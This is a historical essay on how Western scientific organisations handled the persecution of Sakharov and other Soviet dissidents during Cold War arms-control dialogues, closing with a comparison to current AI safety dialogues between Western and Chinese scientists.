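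Another objection was that boycotts punished individual scientists for what their government had done, such as putting Orlov in a camp. Press had testified that the Soviet authorities had recently begun letting younger scientists, including Jewish scientists, join long research exchanges. Refusing all Soviet visitors would hurt these scientists as much as the officials.

Frank von Hippel, the Federation's chairman, said his organisation wanted "pressure not punishment". The individual pledges ended when the adopted scientist regained his rights, so the Soviet government could restore the exchanges whenever it chose. But the young physicist still lost his visit and had no say in the government's decision. The Federation's pledge was easier to defend than the SOS one because it covered only official exchanges and Soviet representatives.

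SOS also used more selective methods. It tried to move international conferences out of the Soviet Union, and it publicly protested when prominent Soviet scientists who had led attacks on Sakharov visited the United States. In 1984, when the authorities would not let Yelena Bonner go abroad for medical treatment, SOS recruited 55 Western scientists who offered to travel to the Soviet Union and stay there as a guarantee that her trip would be solely for medical purposes.

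## Did silence protect the arms control talks?

The case for Pugwash's reticence depends on the prediction that Moscow would have stopped sending people to talk about arms control if Pugwash had publicly criticised the Soviet government over Sakharov. Pugwash's Council made no such criticism in its statements of 1980 and 1981, so its own record cannot be used to test the prediction. The best available test is what happened to the Federation of American Scientists and the US National Academy of Sciences, which both protested loudly and still wanted to discuss nuclear weapons with Soviet scientists.

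### The National Academy's arms talks

In May 1980, three months after suspending its joint meetings with the Soviet Academy, the National Academy set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC). It was now proposing a new series of talks with the Soviet Academy. Marvin Goldberger, president of the California Institute of Technology, chaired the sixteen-member committee.

A top-secret Communist Party file, translated into English as the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016), records part of the Soviet response. The Soviet Academy told the Party's Central Committee that at meetings in June and August 1980 the Americans had proposed talks on security and disarmament. On 16 December the Central Committee's Secretariat agreed to receive an American delegation in Moscow the following month for preliminary talks. All five secretaries listed as voting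 were in favour, including Mikhail Suslov, the Party's chief ideologist.

The Soviet Academy's letter suggests why this was easy to approve. It reported that T. Malone, the National Academy's foreign secretary, thought arms talks could help restore the meetings "broken off at the beginning of this year by the American side". The suspension had not deterred the Soviet Academy, and may have given it another reason to accept. The letter also said that CISAC's members wanted to send recommendations to their governments without much publicity, which would have reassured officials who disliked public criticism.

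The dates of the talks come mainly from *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), a history by the National Research Council, the National Academy's research arm. Specialists from the two academies held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first full meeting in January 1982. The history does not mention the talks planned for January 1981, which may have been a smaller visit or may have been postponed until June. The National Academy exempted the arms talks from its suspension, which it later extended and did not lift until 1985. So for about three years American scientists held regular arms talks with Soviet colleagues while their Academy refused to hold ordinary seminars with them.

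The talks also lasted. A catalogue entry for Rusten, in *Excerpts from the Minutes of the Meeting between CISAC and the Academy*, shows that the two sides met in April 1986, when Sakharov was still in Gorky. By 2004 they had met 30 times. The suspension harmed the National Academy's other links with the Soviet Academy, which its council thought had withered by 1985, but it did not harm these talks.

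It is less clear how openly CISAC's members criticised the Soviet government once they were in Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Visit to Moscow initiates Star Wars Dialogue* (1983), a travel memoir by its director, Jeremy Stone, records Yelena Bonner's complaint that a National Academy delegation had failed to meet her for lunch in October 1982. She said an embarrassed American embassy official had told her that the Soviet authorities would end the disarmament talks if the delegation saw her. She called the threat "blackmail" and a bluff, since a government that wanted disarmament would hardly give up the talks over a meal.

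Goldberger, who led the delegation, denied this. He said the embassy had warned him that Bonner planned a press conference around the lunch on the first day of the talks, which the delegates thought would be a provocative way to begin. He also said they had never asked to see her. Neither account is neutral, and Bonner's was second-hand, but in both the delegates stayed away from her for the sake of the talks.

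The National Academy had protested publicly at home but behaved cautiously in Moscow. Its experience is good evidence that Soviet leaders would talk to an institution that had publicly punished them, but weaker evidence of how they would have treated delegates who raised the dispute in meetings.

### The Federation goes back to Moscow

Unlike Pugwash, the Federation of American Scientists did raise the persecution of scientists with the Soviets, and at first it lost access as a result. In 1980, some months after Sakharov's exile, the Soviet authorities politely refused Stone a visa when he wanted to visit to complain about it. The Federation retaliated by telling the Soviet embassy that it would no longer receive embassy staff unless the ambassador himself asked it to. The break lasted three years.

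Relations revived when President Reagan proposed a space-based missile defence in March 1983. Soviet scientists sent an open letter to the West about anti-missile weapons, the Federation answered it, and the president of the Soviet Academy sent a friendly reply. The Federation then proposed sending a delegation to discuss missile defence, and made clear that its members would also complain about Sakharov. The delegation arrived in Moscow in November as guests of Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy.

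The talks took place in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia. On the second day Stone and his colleagues used a gap in the programme to raise Sakharov's case with Velikhov and with Anatoly Gromyko, a historian of Africa and the foreign minister's son. They called the case a political time bomb and asked whether Sakharov could move closer to Moscow or to a hospital for academicians. After a while Gromyko walked out, but Velikhov stayed and said secrecy was a real problem.

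Nobody broke off the talks, and that afternoon Velikhov summed up what the two sides had agreed, above all a joint conference in the United States the following May on strengthening the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited missile defences. The Soviet Academy also decided to send Velikhov and three others to a forum on nuclear war that Senator Edward Kennedy was holding in Washington. By contrast, the two governments' negotiations on intermediate-range missiles collapsed that same week.

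John Holdren, the Federation's vice-chairman, also chaired the US Pugwash Committee, and during the trip he settled the details of a Pugwash conference on freezing nuclear arsenals. The delegation had announced that it would protest about Sakharov, and it did so, yet a leading American Pugwashite travelling with it could still do Pugwash's business with the Soviet side.

The protests caused Stone some difficulty with the Soviets. One Soviet participant told him that the bureaucracy regarded him as persona non grata and that getting him in had been difficult, though Stone thought this was exaggerated. Georgy Arbatov, who headed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, hinted that Stone should have learned his lesson. Stone also failed to get an appointment he had hoped for at the Foreign Ministry. He is the main witness to what his outspokenness achieved and was proud of it,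 but he also recorded these snubs.

The Federation's attitude to Sakharov had hardly changed between the refused visa and the invitation. But Moscow now badly wanted American allies against Reagan's missile defence plan, and the Federation had been arguing against such defences for two decades. Soviet officials seem to have decided whom to admit mainly by what they hoped to gain. That undermines the idea that politeness preserved access, but it also means that critics with less to offer might have waited longer than three years.

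### What the quiet organisations kept

Pugwash kept its access. Rotblat, by then its president, told a *Physics Today* reporter in 1989 that its channels had stayed open when official communication failed over Berlin, Cuba, Vietnam and Afghanistan. The magazine's article on that year's conference, *Pugwash*, credits the organization with helping to prepare four arms agreements between 1963 and 1972. Sakharov was not exiled to Gorky until years later, so silence about his exile cannot have helped with those agreements.

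From 1980, Pugwash held workshops in Geneva where Soviet and American specialists could discuss, outside the official talks, problems in the negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) cite research in which the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits Pugwash with a part in preparing both that treaty and the ABM Treaty. They also warn that its influence is hard to measure because it worked informally and many of the records are still secret.

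Only one explicit Soviet threat to Pugwash is on record. In 1975 Stone, with Sakharov's permission, wrote to Pugwash's central committee suggesting that Sakharov take part in meetings held in the Soviet Union. The head of the Soviet Pugwash group later told Stone, in a fatherly way, that the group had discussed the idea and that none of them would attend if Sakharov did.

This is the best evidence Pugwash's defenders have, and it comes from one of the organisation's critics. It shows that Soviet participants were prepared to boycott a meeting over Sakharov, but they were objecting to his presence, not to a statement about him. Meeting him would have meant publicly accepting as a colleague a man some of them had denounced in *Pravda*, whereas they could have ignored or disowned a foreign protest. At the Hamburg Forum in February 1980, Soviet delegates stayed in their seats while Philip Handler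 named the prisoners.

The other quiet organisation was International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Its founders were two cardiologists, Bernard Lown of Boston and Yevgeny Chazov of Moscow, who was Leonid Brezhnev's personal doctor. In December 1980 they met two American and two Soviet colleagues in Geneva and agreed to discuss only nuclear war. Maddocks (2014), a history by an officer of an Australian physicians' peace group, lists the subjects they ruled out: conventional arms, nuclear power, human rights and problems specific to any one country.

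IPPNW's rule was stricter than Pugwash's practice and more consistent. An organisation that kept to it could not criticise Israel or South Africa while ignoring Sakharov's exile in Gorky. Abrams (1988), in *Don't Link U.S.-Soviet Exchanges To Human Rights*, defended the rule by arguing that IPPNW had to recognise that its doctors lived in both democracies and dictatorships.

With the rule in place, IPPNW grew far beyond anything Pugwash attempted. By 1985 it had 135,000 members, 60,000 of them in the Soviet Union, according to the Nobel Prize website's *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*. Soviet and American doctors appeared together on Moscow television to describe what a nuclear war would do. The authorities seem unlikely to have allowed that to a movement that campaigned for Sakharov, although the Federation's Frank von Hippel also spoke briefly on Soviet national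 television during the 1983 visit. He spoke about the futility of defending against nuclear weapons, a message that, like the doctors', suited the Soviet government.

| Organisation | What it said about Sakharov | Access it kept | What the talks produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | No protest in its official statements of 1980 and 1981 | Meetings continued throughout | Geneva workshops on the problems facing the missile negotiators |
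| IPPNW | Nothing, under a founding rule against discussing human rights | Continuous from 1980, with a mass Soviet membership | Joint broadcasts and a public campaign to end nuclear testing |
| Federation of American Scientists | Public protest and a boycott from 1980; complaints in person in 1983 | A refused visa in 1980; talks in the Soviet Union in 1983 | Plans for a conference on the ABM Treaty; a Soviet delegation's visit to Washington |
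| National Academy | Suspension of joint meetings from 1980 to 1985 | Soviet approval for arms talks in December 1980; full meetings from January 1982 | Regular closed meetings on arms control |

The last column is the weakest part of the comparison, and its evidence is much less firm than the evidence on access. It lists mostly meetings and plans for more meetings, and there is no good way to tell which of them changed a government's position.

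### What the comparison cannot settle

Four organisations are too few to establish a rule, and these four were very different. The Federation was a lobby of about 5,000 scientists, and the National Academy advised the American government. Neither needed Soviet agreement to protest, and no Soviet colleague had to answer for what they said, whereas the Soviet members of Pugwash's Council would have had to answer for any statement it made about Sakharov.

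The four groups were also partly connected. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who belonged to Pugwash from the start, traced CISAC's origins to the Pugwash meetings. Goldberger had once chaired the Federation, and Holdren worked for both the Federation and Pugwash. The protesters may have found it easier to return because quieter people had kept the discussions going. The Federation evidently saw some value in that, since it had exempted Pugwash from its boycott.

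Soviet policy also changed under Gorbachev, from 1985, so the treaties of the following years are poor evidence for either side. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist who had attended the first Pugwash conference, argued in 1987 that Western criticism on human rights had "not diminished the eagerness of the Soviets" for arms negotiations. His remarks appear in *Human Rights and Human Survival* (National Academies Press), the record of a symposium held after Yuri Orlov's release. His judgment carries some weight because he firmly opposed making arms control depend on human rights, but he was drawing largely on Gorbachev's first two years. The Secretariat's vote of 1980 and the Tbilisi talks of 1983 are better evidence because they took place under Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov, when the authorities were still jailing dissidents and had no intention of releasing Sakharov.

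Moscow certainly preferred silence, but that does not mean it made silence a condition of contact. According to another National Academies Press history, Soviet officials welcomed renewed exchanges between the academies in the mid-1980s as long as the Americans kept to science. Yet they signed a 1986 agreement with a clause on "the environment affecting cooperation", which both sides understood to mean human rights. Orlov told the 1987 symposium that the Soviet side might bluff about refusing contacts, but had far more to gain from them than the Americans did.

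The claim that open protest would have ended the arms talks is therefore wrong for the two American bodies. It is unproven for Pugwash, and how plausible it is depends on who was protesting. The 1975 threat suggests that a Council statement naming Sakharov carried a real risk. A protest by American or British Pugwashites in their own names was much closer to what the Federation did in Tbilisi, where the only damage was one angry exit.

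### What silence cost

Silence also had a drawback that its defenders rarely considered. In 1980 the US House intelligence committee received a report that Soviet delegates were using the Pugwash conferences to promote propaganda. This was probably part of the committee's inquiry that February, whose hearings were published as *Soviet covert action (the forgery offensive)* (1980). The charge against Pugwash was at most a side issue in the inquiry. When the committee released a CIA study on 19 February, the U.S. News & World Report article *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style* (1980) concentrated on forged documents meant to discredit the United States.

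If the report did come from that inquiry, it reached Congress within a month of Sakharov's exile, too early to be a response to Pugwash's silence about the exile. It reflected an older suspicion that Moscow was exploiting well-meaning Western scientists. Pugwash's reluctance to criticise Soviet conduct made that suspicion harder to answer, and even one statement about Sakharov would have been useful proof of its independence.

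IPPNW fared worse. When it won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1985, attention turned to Chazov, by then a deputy health minister and a member of the Party's Central Committee, who had signed a public attack on Sakharov in 1973. The Los Angeles Times' *Kohl Joins Nobel Protest* reported that the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, and nine other European Christian Democratic leaders had asked the Nobel committee not to give Chazov the prize. They said he was one of 25 academicians who had slandered Sakharov, which suggests they meant a different text from the letter of the forty in *Pravda*. They also claimed that the attack had led to Sakharov's exile, which is doubtful because the exile came more than six years later.

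The day before the ceremony, reporters in Oslo pressed Chazov about 1973. He said he had not expected the question and was there "as a representative of doctors against nuclear war", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Doctors Assist Heart Attack Victim* (1985). A Soviet television journalist then collapsed during the questions, and Chazov and Lown helped to resuscitate him.

Chazov answered by applying IPPNW's founding rule to himself. The doctors had agreed not to discuss human rights so that politics would not divide them, but the agreement did not bind journalists, chancellors or the demonstrators who turned out for Sakharov during the award ceremony. The rule also made it hard for Lown to defend the prize, because he could not distance the movement from what Chazov had signed without breaking the rule. Instead, he ranked survival above other rights. An essay in Chronicles,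 a magazine hostile to IPPNW, quotes him as calling it "the most fundamental of all rights". The Pugwash Council had said much the same at Banff.

Orlov made a more damaging criticism at the 1987 symposium, where he said he knew of no Soviet member of IPPNW who had publicly criticised his own government's nuclear policy. He thought the Soviet doctors had improved their government's image in the West without demonstrably affecting its military policies. Orlov could not know what Chazov said privately to Brezhnev or his successors, and the Soviet Union did halt its nuclear tests for a time from August 1985, as IPPNW had been urging, though it is uncertain whether the doctors influenced that decision. But he was right that the Western public heard American doctors criticise both governments, while Soviet doctors criticised only the American one.

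It is much harder to show that officials ignored either organisation's views on weapons because of its silence about Sakharov. Kohl's letter is the closest evidence, but it was about an award. According to Maddocks, Heiner Geissler, the general secretary of Kohl's party, thought NATO deserved the prize more, so Geissler would probably have opposed an anti-nuclear movement whatever it said about dissidents. Reagan said nothing about the award, but he could have had several reasons for that.

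Pugwash's standing with governments seems to have survived. Kraft and colleagues note that both Henry Kissinger and Gorbachev acknowledged its work, and in July 1989 President George Bush sent its conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a message praising its contributions to peace. Such messages are partly a courtesy, and by then the dispute over Sakharov's exile in Gorky had ended. Sakharov attended the conference as a newly elected member of the Soviet parliament. The Pugwash Council that week included John Holdren, who had gone to Tbilisi with the Federation's delegation, and Anatoly Gromyko, who had walked out when the delegation raised Sakharov's case.

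## Did pressure help the persecuted scientists?

The Federation of American Scientists and the US National Academy of Sciences protested and still got their arms talks, but it is harder to tell whether the protests helped people like Sakharov, as they were meant to. Help could mean getting someone released, getting the authorities to treat him better, or letting him know that colleagues abroad had not forgotten him. Scientists were never the only people applying pressure, so when Moscow gave way, it is often unclear whose pressure had worked.

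### The press campaign of 1973

The first apparent success came in September 1973, when Soviet newspapers abruptly ended a ten-day campaign against Sakharov. *Time* credited "a massive wave of protest" in the United States and Europe. A decade later, in the introduction to *Andrei Sakharov From Exile*, the president of the International League for Human Rights wrote that Philip Handler's message to the president of the Soviet Academy had helped to end the campaign.

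Many others besides Handler spoke up for Sakharov. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, whose policy of reconciliation Moscow valued, declared his solidarity with him. Congress was considering a bill to give the Soviet Union normal trade terms, and Wilbur Mills, who chaired the committee handling it, said he could not support more trade if it meant "the martyrdom of men of genius". The talks that led to the Helsinki Final Act were about to begin in Geneva. Moscow also stopped jamming several Western radio stations.

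Time quoted an American specialist who guessed that the National Academy's threat might have more effect than the loss of trade terms, because Moscow badly wanted Western technology. But the Soviet government also had a trade bill and a major conference at stake, which gave it reason enough to call off its press campaign even without the Academy's threat.

The relief had ended by 1975, when 72 members of the Soviet Academy signed a letter against Sakharov's Nobel Peace Prize. The Bukovsky Archive's *Andrei Sakharov*, an index of declassified Soviet papers, lists a memo in which the Academy's Presidium explained why five eminent members, including the physicists Pyotr Kapitsa and Vitaly Ginzburg, had refused to sign.

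### An academician in exile

Those refusals may help explain why the Soviet Academy did not expel Sakharov after January 1980, since its leaders could not be sure that every member would support it. The National Academy's suspension of joint meetings that spring may also have made expulsion look more damaging, though this is only a plausible guess. Sakharov complained, however, that the Armenian Academy of Sciences had secretly expelled Orlov while members of the Soviet Academy ignored it.

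In an unsigned letter of January 1983, reprinted in *Andrei Sakharov From Exile*, some of Sakharov's colleagues in Moscow claimed that the American suspension had forced the KGB to change its line. They wrote that its officers had previously called Sakharov a traitor who had deteriorated as a scientist long ago, but now said that "Academician Sakharov has every opportunity for scientific work in Gorky". His colleagues thought the suspension might even have saved his life. They gave no evidence, and they were trying to persuade foreign scientists to keep protesting, but they were better placed than anyone abroad to notice a change in official language.

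Sakharov still did not have a normal scientific life after the official line on him became politer. In an October 1986 letter to Gorbachev, he called his colleagues' rare visits a fiction of scientific communication. *Andrei Sakharov's Historic Letter to Mikhail Gorbachev* (Glezin, 2025) reproduces the full text.

The Moscow colleagues also warned visitors that expressing concern to Soviet officials in private was not enough, because the KGB would cite the visit as proof that the West had forgotten Sakharov and accepted his exile. They advised visitors instead to send an open letter by registered post from Moscow, publish it in the West and give copies to Academy officials. They named several officials who could take the matter directly to the government, including Velikhov, whom the Federation's delegation confronted in Tbilisi later that year.

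### The hunger strikes

Sakharov's clearest victory was his 1981 hunger strike, which won an exit visa for Liza Alexeyeva, his stepson's fiancée. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he announced the strike a month ahead, in telegrams to Brezhnev and the president of the Soviet Academy, partly so that the KGB could let her leave quietly and save face. Some dissidents criticised him for risking his life over a family matter.

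The hunger strike quickly drew international attention. On 4 December the acting US national security adviser sent President Reagan a memorandum about it (Nance (1981), in *Sakharov Hunger Strike*). The Press (1981), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had condemned the couple's treatment and that Western diplomats in Moscow had told reporters the affair was highly embarrassing to the Kremlin.

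On 8 December a KGB officer told Sakharov that the authorities could reconsider his request favourably if he ate. Sakharov and Bonner, whom the authorities had put in separate hospitals, refused to decide until they were together. Once reunited, they insisted that the officer speak to the president of the Soviet Academy in front of them to guarantee the promise.

Publicity alone had not won Alexeyeva a visa, though the couple had already publicised her case for two years. The strike gave the authorities a deadline, and foreign attention made it harder for them to let Sakharov die. They could also end the affair with a small concession, since giving a visa to a young woman who was not a dissident leader changed nothing in Soviet policy.

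Even then the KGB kept Sakharov in hospital. The Bukovsky Archive index summarises a report of 28 December 1981 as recording a decision to hold him longer "to prevent his participation in the Pugwash Conference". This is puzzling, because he could not leave Gorky anyway. Perhaps the KGB feared that he would send a message to a Pugwash audience, as he had in 1975, when the KGB reported to the Central Committee on his declaration to a Pugwash meeting in Kyoto.

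Private questions to Soviet leaders could also go badly. In the summer of 1983, visiting American senators asked Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, about Sakharov. According to Sakharov, Andropov called him mentally unstable.

Sakharov's 1984 hunger strike to get Bonner medical treatment abroad failed completely. By Sakharov.space's count, he fasted for 26 days, while hospital staff force-fed him. That August, a court sentenced Bonner to exile. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) describes a smuggled letter in which he compared his treatment that summer to George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

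Foreign concern in 1984 mainly led the KGB to step up its publicity. It sent the Politburo a memorandum on how to deny foreign reports that Sakharov and his wife were in poor health. According to a British newspaper report summarised in Papers Past's *Dissident 'signed away his rights'*, the KGB also doctored a film to show Sakharov living normally when he was in fact on hunger strike.

Bonner suffered greatly for carrying Sakharov's appeals to Moscow. Sakharov had warned in the League's pamphlet that she was in more danger than he was. He still asked for more attention, which he called "our only protection".

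In 1985 Sakharov tried again, fasting for 178 days with a break in July. On 29 July he wrote to Gorbachev, offering to stop making public statements except in exceptional situations if Bonner could go abroad. The Politburo discussed the letter a month later. The Wilson Center's *Meeting of the Politburo of the CC CPSU, Regarding Yelena Bonner's Request* (1985) gives the working notes in English.

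Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, favoured letting Bonner go for three months because it would look humanitarian, but he wanted a decision at once. If the Politburo waited until just before or after Gorbachev's meetings with Presidents Mitterrand and Reagan, he said, "it will be seen as a concession, which is undesirable". Pyotr Demichev wanted to wait, in case Bonner started an anti-Soviet campaign before the meetings. Gorbachev asked whether it would hurt them more to let her go or to stop her. He then proposed telling Sakharov that the answer depended on how he and Bonner behaved.

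Everyone in the discussion considered reactions in the West, but nobody mentioned foreign scientists. International pressure also worked both for and against the trip, because refusing it would be embarrassing but giving in would be humiliating. The government agreed to the trip that October, after Bonner promised in writing not to meet the foreign press. She had her heart surgery and stayed nearly silent for several months, which benefited Moscow because she was the couple's most effective spokeswoman.

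### Shcharansky and Orlov

Governments took the final steps that freed both men. Shcharansky left in February 1986 in a prisoner exchange, which only governments could arrange. SOS's boycott had not freed him, but the group had kept his name before the public for almost eight years, which may have helped to put him on the list.

The evidence on Orlov is much better. On 22 September 1986 Gorbachev discussed him with senior colleagues, and an aide took notes (Chernyaev (1986), in *Notes from the Politburo Session*). Reagan had agreed to a summit at Reykjavik on condition that there was a solution to the case of Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist whom the KGB had arrested, and a positive response to a list of dissidents headed by Sakharov.

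Gorbachev wanted the summit and said, "Let Orlov go in a month," but he was anxious "not to lose face" and for the time being would concede nothing beyond Daniloff and Orlov. Orlov left for the United States in October, before the two leaders met. Evidence of linkage is seldom more direct than this, though Reagan had used a summit as leverage, not the arms treaties that Sakharov wanted to keep free of conditions.

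Orlov's case also shows how weak the scientists' pressure had been on its own. Despite the SOS moratorium, he served his full camp term and about half his exile. The scientists' best claim to some credit for his release is that they helped make an obscure physicist important enough for an American president to ask for him. Sakharov had recommended that kind of official intervention in 1981. However, it is not documented how Orlov's name came to matter so much in the negotiations.

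### Why Gorbachev let Sakharov go home

Sakharov headed the same American list, but Gorbachev did not release him in September. Three months later, Gorbachev let him return to Moscow without getting anyone in exchange.

Glezin argues that the new leadership's political will decided the matter, not Western pressure or the death of the writer Anatoly Marchenko in prison. He relies mainly on Alexander Yakovlev, Gorbachev's closest ally among the reformers, who said that pressure only made the leadership react more sharply and put things off. Glezin adds that Sakharov's situation got worse as the West pressed harder, and that no protest had prevented his exile or Bonner's.

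Yakovlev's recollection is consistent with Chebrikov's dislike of appearing to concede. But protests grew when the authorities treated Sakharov worse, so protest and mistreatment would have increased together even if protest did no harm. And in 1973 and 1981, the authorities gave way while the protests were at their height.

The strongest evidence for Glezin's view is the timing. American scientists boycotted the Soviet Union under Brezhnev, Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, and none let Sakharov go home. Gorbachev let him return within two years of taking power. The Bukovsky Archive's *Political Prisoners & State criminals* (2016) reports that on 25 September 1986, when Sakharov was still in Gorky, the Politburo also considered freeing between a third and a half of all political prisoners if they agreed to stop their activities. Many of these prisoners had no foreign academy campaigning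 for them.

Gorbachev later gave a flattering account of his motives, saying that he freed Sakharov for the same reasons that he led the country towards freedom. But in August 1985 he had been willing to make Bonner's treatment depend on the couple's good behaviour. When Sakharov asked him by telephone to release everyone convicted for their beliefs, he answered, "I don't agree with you."

A secret memorandum of 9 December 1986, translated as the Bukovsky Archive's *Release Sakharov & Bonner* (2017), gives the official case for the release. Chebrikov signed it with Yegor Ligachev, a senior Politburo member, and Gury Marchuk, the president of the Soviet Academy. They argued that if Sakharov stayed in Gorky he might resume his anti-Soviet activities, given his wife's influence and "the continuing interest in the West in the so-called 'Sakharov problem'". Bringing him home, they wrote, would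 have "fewer political costs now than his continued isolation".

These reasons may not be entirely candid. Andrei Grachev, then a Central Committee official, recalled that when he and Yakovlev prepared papers on Sakharov, they did not mention that the exile was illegal. They argued only that it was no longer expedient, because this might persuade the hardliners. If the December memorandum followed the same tactic, Western interest may have been an argument chosen to suit its readers. But the tactic could work only if the hardliners also thought that foreign concern about Sakharov was harmful to the Soviet Union.

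Bonner's explanation accounts for this better than Glezin's. She credited Western scientists and politicians, and also the wish of some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev and Yakovlev, to look more civilised abroad. She thought these leaders knew they could not do so while Sakharov was in exile, and that looking more civilised helped them against opponents inside the Party. Glezin quotes her but gives the West's role little weight.

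Not all campaigners claimed credit for Sakharov's release. Soon after it, Andrew Sessler, a co-founder of SOS, said that "the Soviets are moving to solve some of these problems themselves", Mervis reported in *Sakharov Release May Bolster Ties with West, Say Activists*.

Marchenko's death is the weakest explanation for Sakharov's release. Marchenko died on 8 December after a long hunger strike, and an account published by the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group says the authorities removed the police from Sakharov's door and installed his telephone the next day. But Sakharov dated the telephone to 15 December. Glezin notes that the Politburo had already decided in principle to release Sakharov on 1 December, and Yakovlev said that nobody had mentioned Marchenko. In 1987 Sakharov and Bonner called the death and the release independent. The death might still have hurried the paperwork or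 affected later releases.

Marchenko's case also shows the limits of an appeal from a famous man. In February 1986 Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev describing 14 prisoners, with Marchenko first. In October a deputy prosecutor told Sakharov that the courts had sentenced all 14 properly. Marchenko died two months later.

The change of leadership probably explains why Sakharov came home in 1986 rather than 1983, while Western pressure helps to explain why a reforming leader found his exile so inconvenient. It is much harder to estimate how much scientists contributed, as distinct from presidents, newspapers and Sakharov's own fame.

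### What Soviet officials knew about the scientists

None of the three main records, from August 1985, September 1986 and December 1986, mentions foreign scientists as a reason to release anyone. They mention presidents, propaganda and "the West". But Soviet officials did follow what scientists abroad were doing. In September 1985, for instance, the Central Committee's International Department dealt with a letter in which French academicians defended Sakharov, Shcharansky and Sergei Kovalev. The eleven-page file shows that officials did not simply throw such appeals away, but it does not show that Gorbachev read the letter.

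Most of the KGB's record is missing or closed. *The KGB File of Andrei Sakharov* (Rubenstein and Gribanov, 2008) includes many of the papers released under Boris Yeltsin. But Sakharov's dossier once contained 520 volumes, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), and the 62 reports the Russian authorities handed over in May 1994 were probably a tiny fraction of it. The missing papers could show that the boycotts worried the KGB a great deal, or that it hardly noticed them. The Moscow colleagues claimed in 1983 that the KGB had to report on how well the boycott was working, and such a report would settle much of the argument.

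### Support that reached Gorky

The evidence for moral support is much firmer, because it comes from the people who received it. The American Institute of Physics' *Exile in Gorky 1980-1986* calls the support of Western physicists vitally important to Sakharov and mentions the reprints of scientific articles they sent him. Sakharov thanked his correspondents for the reprints. Even Glezin thinks Western pressure gave human rights defenders moral support, although he doubts it changed many decisions.

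Public support could encourage Sakharov and Bonner in a way that a private appeal to a Soviet official could not, because nobody would have told them about the appeal. No congratulations from the West reached Sakharov on his sixtieth birthday, even from his family, but he could listen to the radio if he walked far enough from his flat to escape the jamming aimed at it. Bonner wrote that the couple were "filled with joy" when they heard the voices of Western scientists.

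They still wanted this support at the end of the exile. On 17 November 1986, a month before Gorbachev telephoned, The Scientist published an article by Bonner (1986), *'We Are Counting on Your Help'*. When Sakharov reached Moscow, he told reporters that scientists, statesmen and friends had defended him for all seven years (Papers Past's *Unrepentant Sakharov returns to Moscow*). His thanks for their defence did not quite amount to crediting them with his release.

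### Back in public life

Sakharov said at the station that he would go on speaking out. In his October letter he had again promised to avoid public issues except when he could not remain silent. The December memorandum had expressed doubt that he would stay out of human rights cases, and he did not. In January 1988, when he met Gorbachev with the board of an international foundation, he gave him a list of 200 political prisoners, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. Gorbachev had let Sakharov, the best-known dissident, go home more than a year earlier, but many less famous prisoners were still waiting to be released.

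Sakharov spoke on human rights and arms control in a closed session of the Moscow peace forum in February 1987, so the account of his speech comes from other participants. Owen Greene, a British physicist, told the Los Angeles Times that Sakharov praised the ABM Treaty and wanted to preserve it. Greene said his criticisms on human rights were "measured and absolutely up front" but took only a few minutes. Lev Sameiko, the session's Soviet host, said Sakharov had endorsed large cuts in nuclear weapons. Participants said he was the only speaker to get two rounds of applause, and the official news agency Tass carried an item about him in its English-language service.

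When Sakharov attended the Pugwash conference of July 1989, he had five months to live.

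## Should AI dialogues with China stay silent on human rights?

Western and Chinese scientists now meet to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, much as Pugwash's participants met to discuss nuclear weapons. Diplomats call such unofficial talks between people from rival states Track II dialogues. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which four computer scientists started in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. China also imprisons scholars, so the Western participants have to decide whether to mention them.

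### The dialogues in late 2026

IDAIS has met five times, most recently in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Each meeting has produced a consensus statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials after meeting in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. The signatories have included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and staff of a research academy under China's industry ministry. Like Pugwash, IDAIS gives Western scientists access to people close to a rival government.

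In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compared IDAIS directly with Pugwash, which he credited with influencing several arms treaties. Gardels, who co-founded the institute that hosted the 2024 meeting in Venice, did not mention Sakharov. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing signatories also appealed to the Cold War, when "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", but did not name Pugwash. Neither text discusses what scientists in such talks owe to jailed colleagues, so applying that part of Pugwash's history to AI goes beyond their arguments.

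Singapore's second international exchange on AI safety research, held in May 2026, covered similar topics and led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes.

The US and Chinese governments opened an official channel in September 2026. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said that the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models and to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency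 Sputnik.

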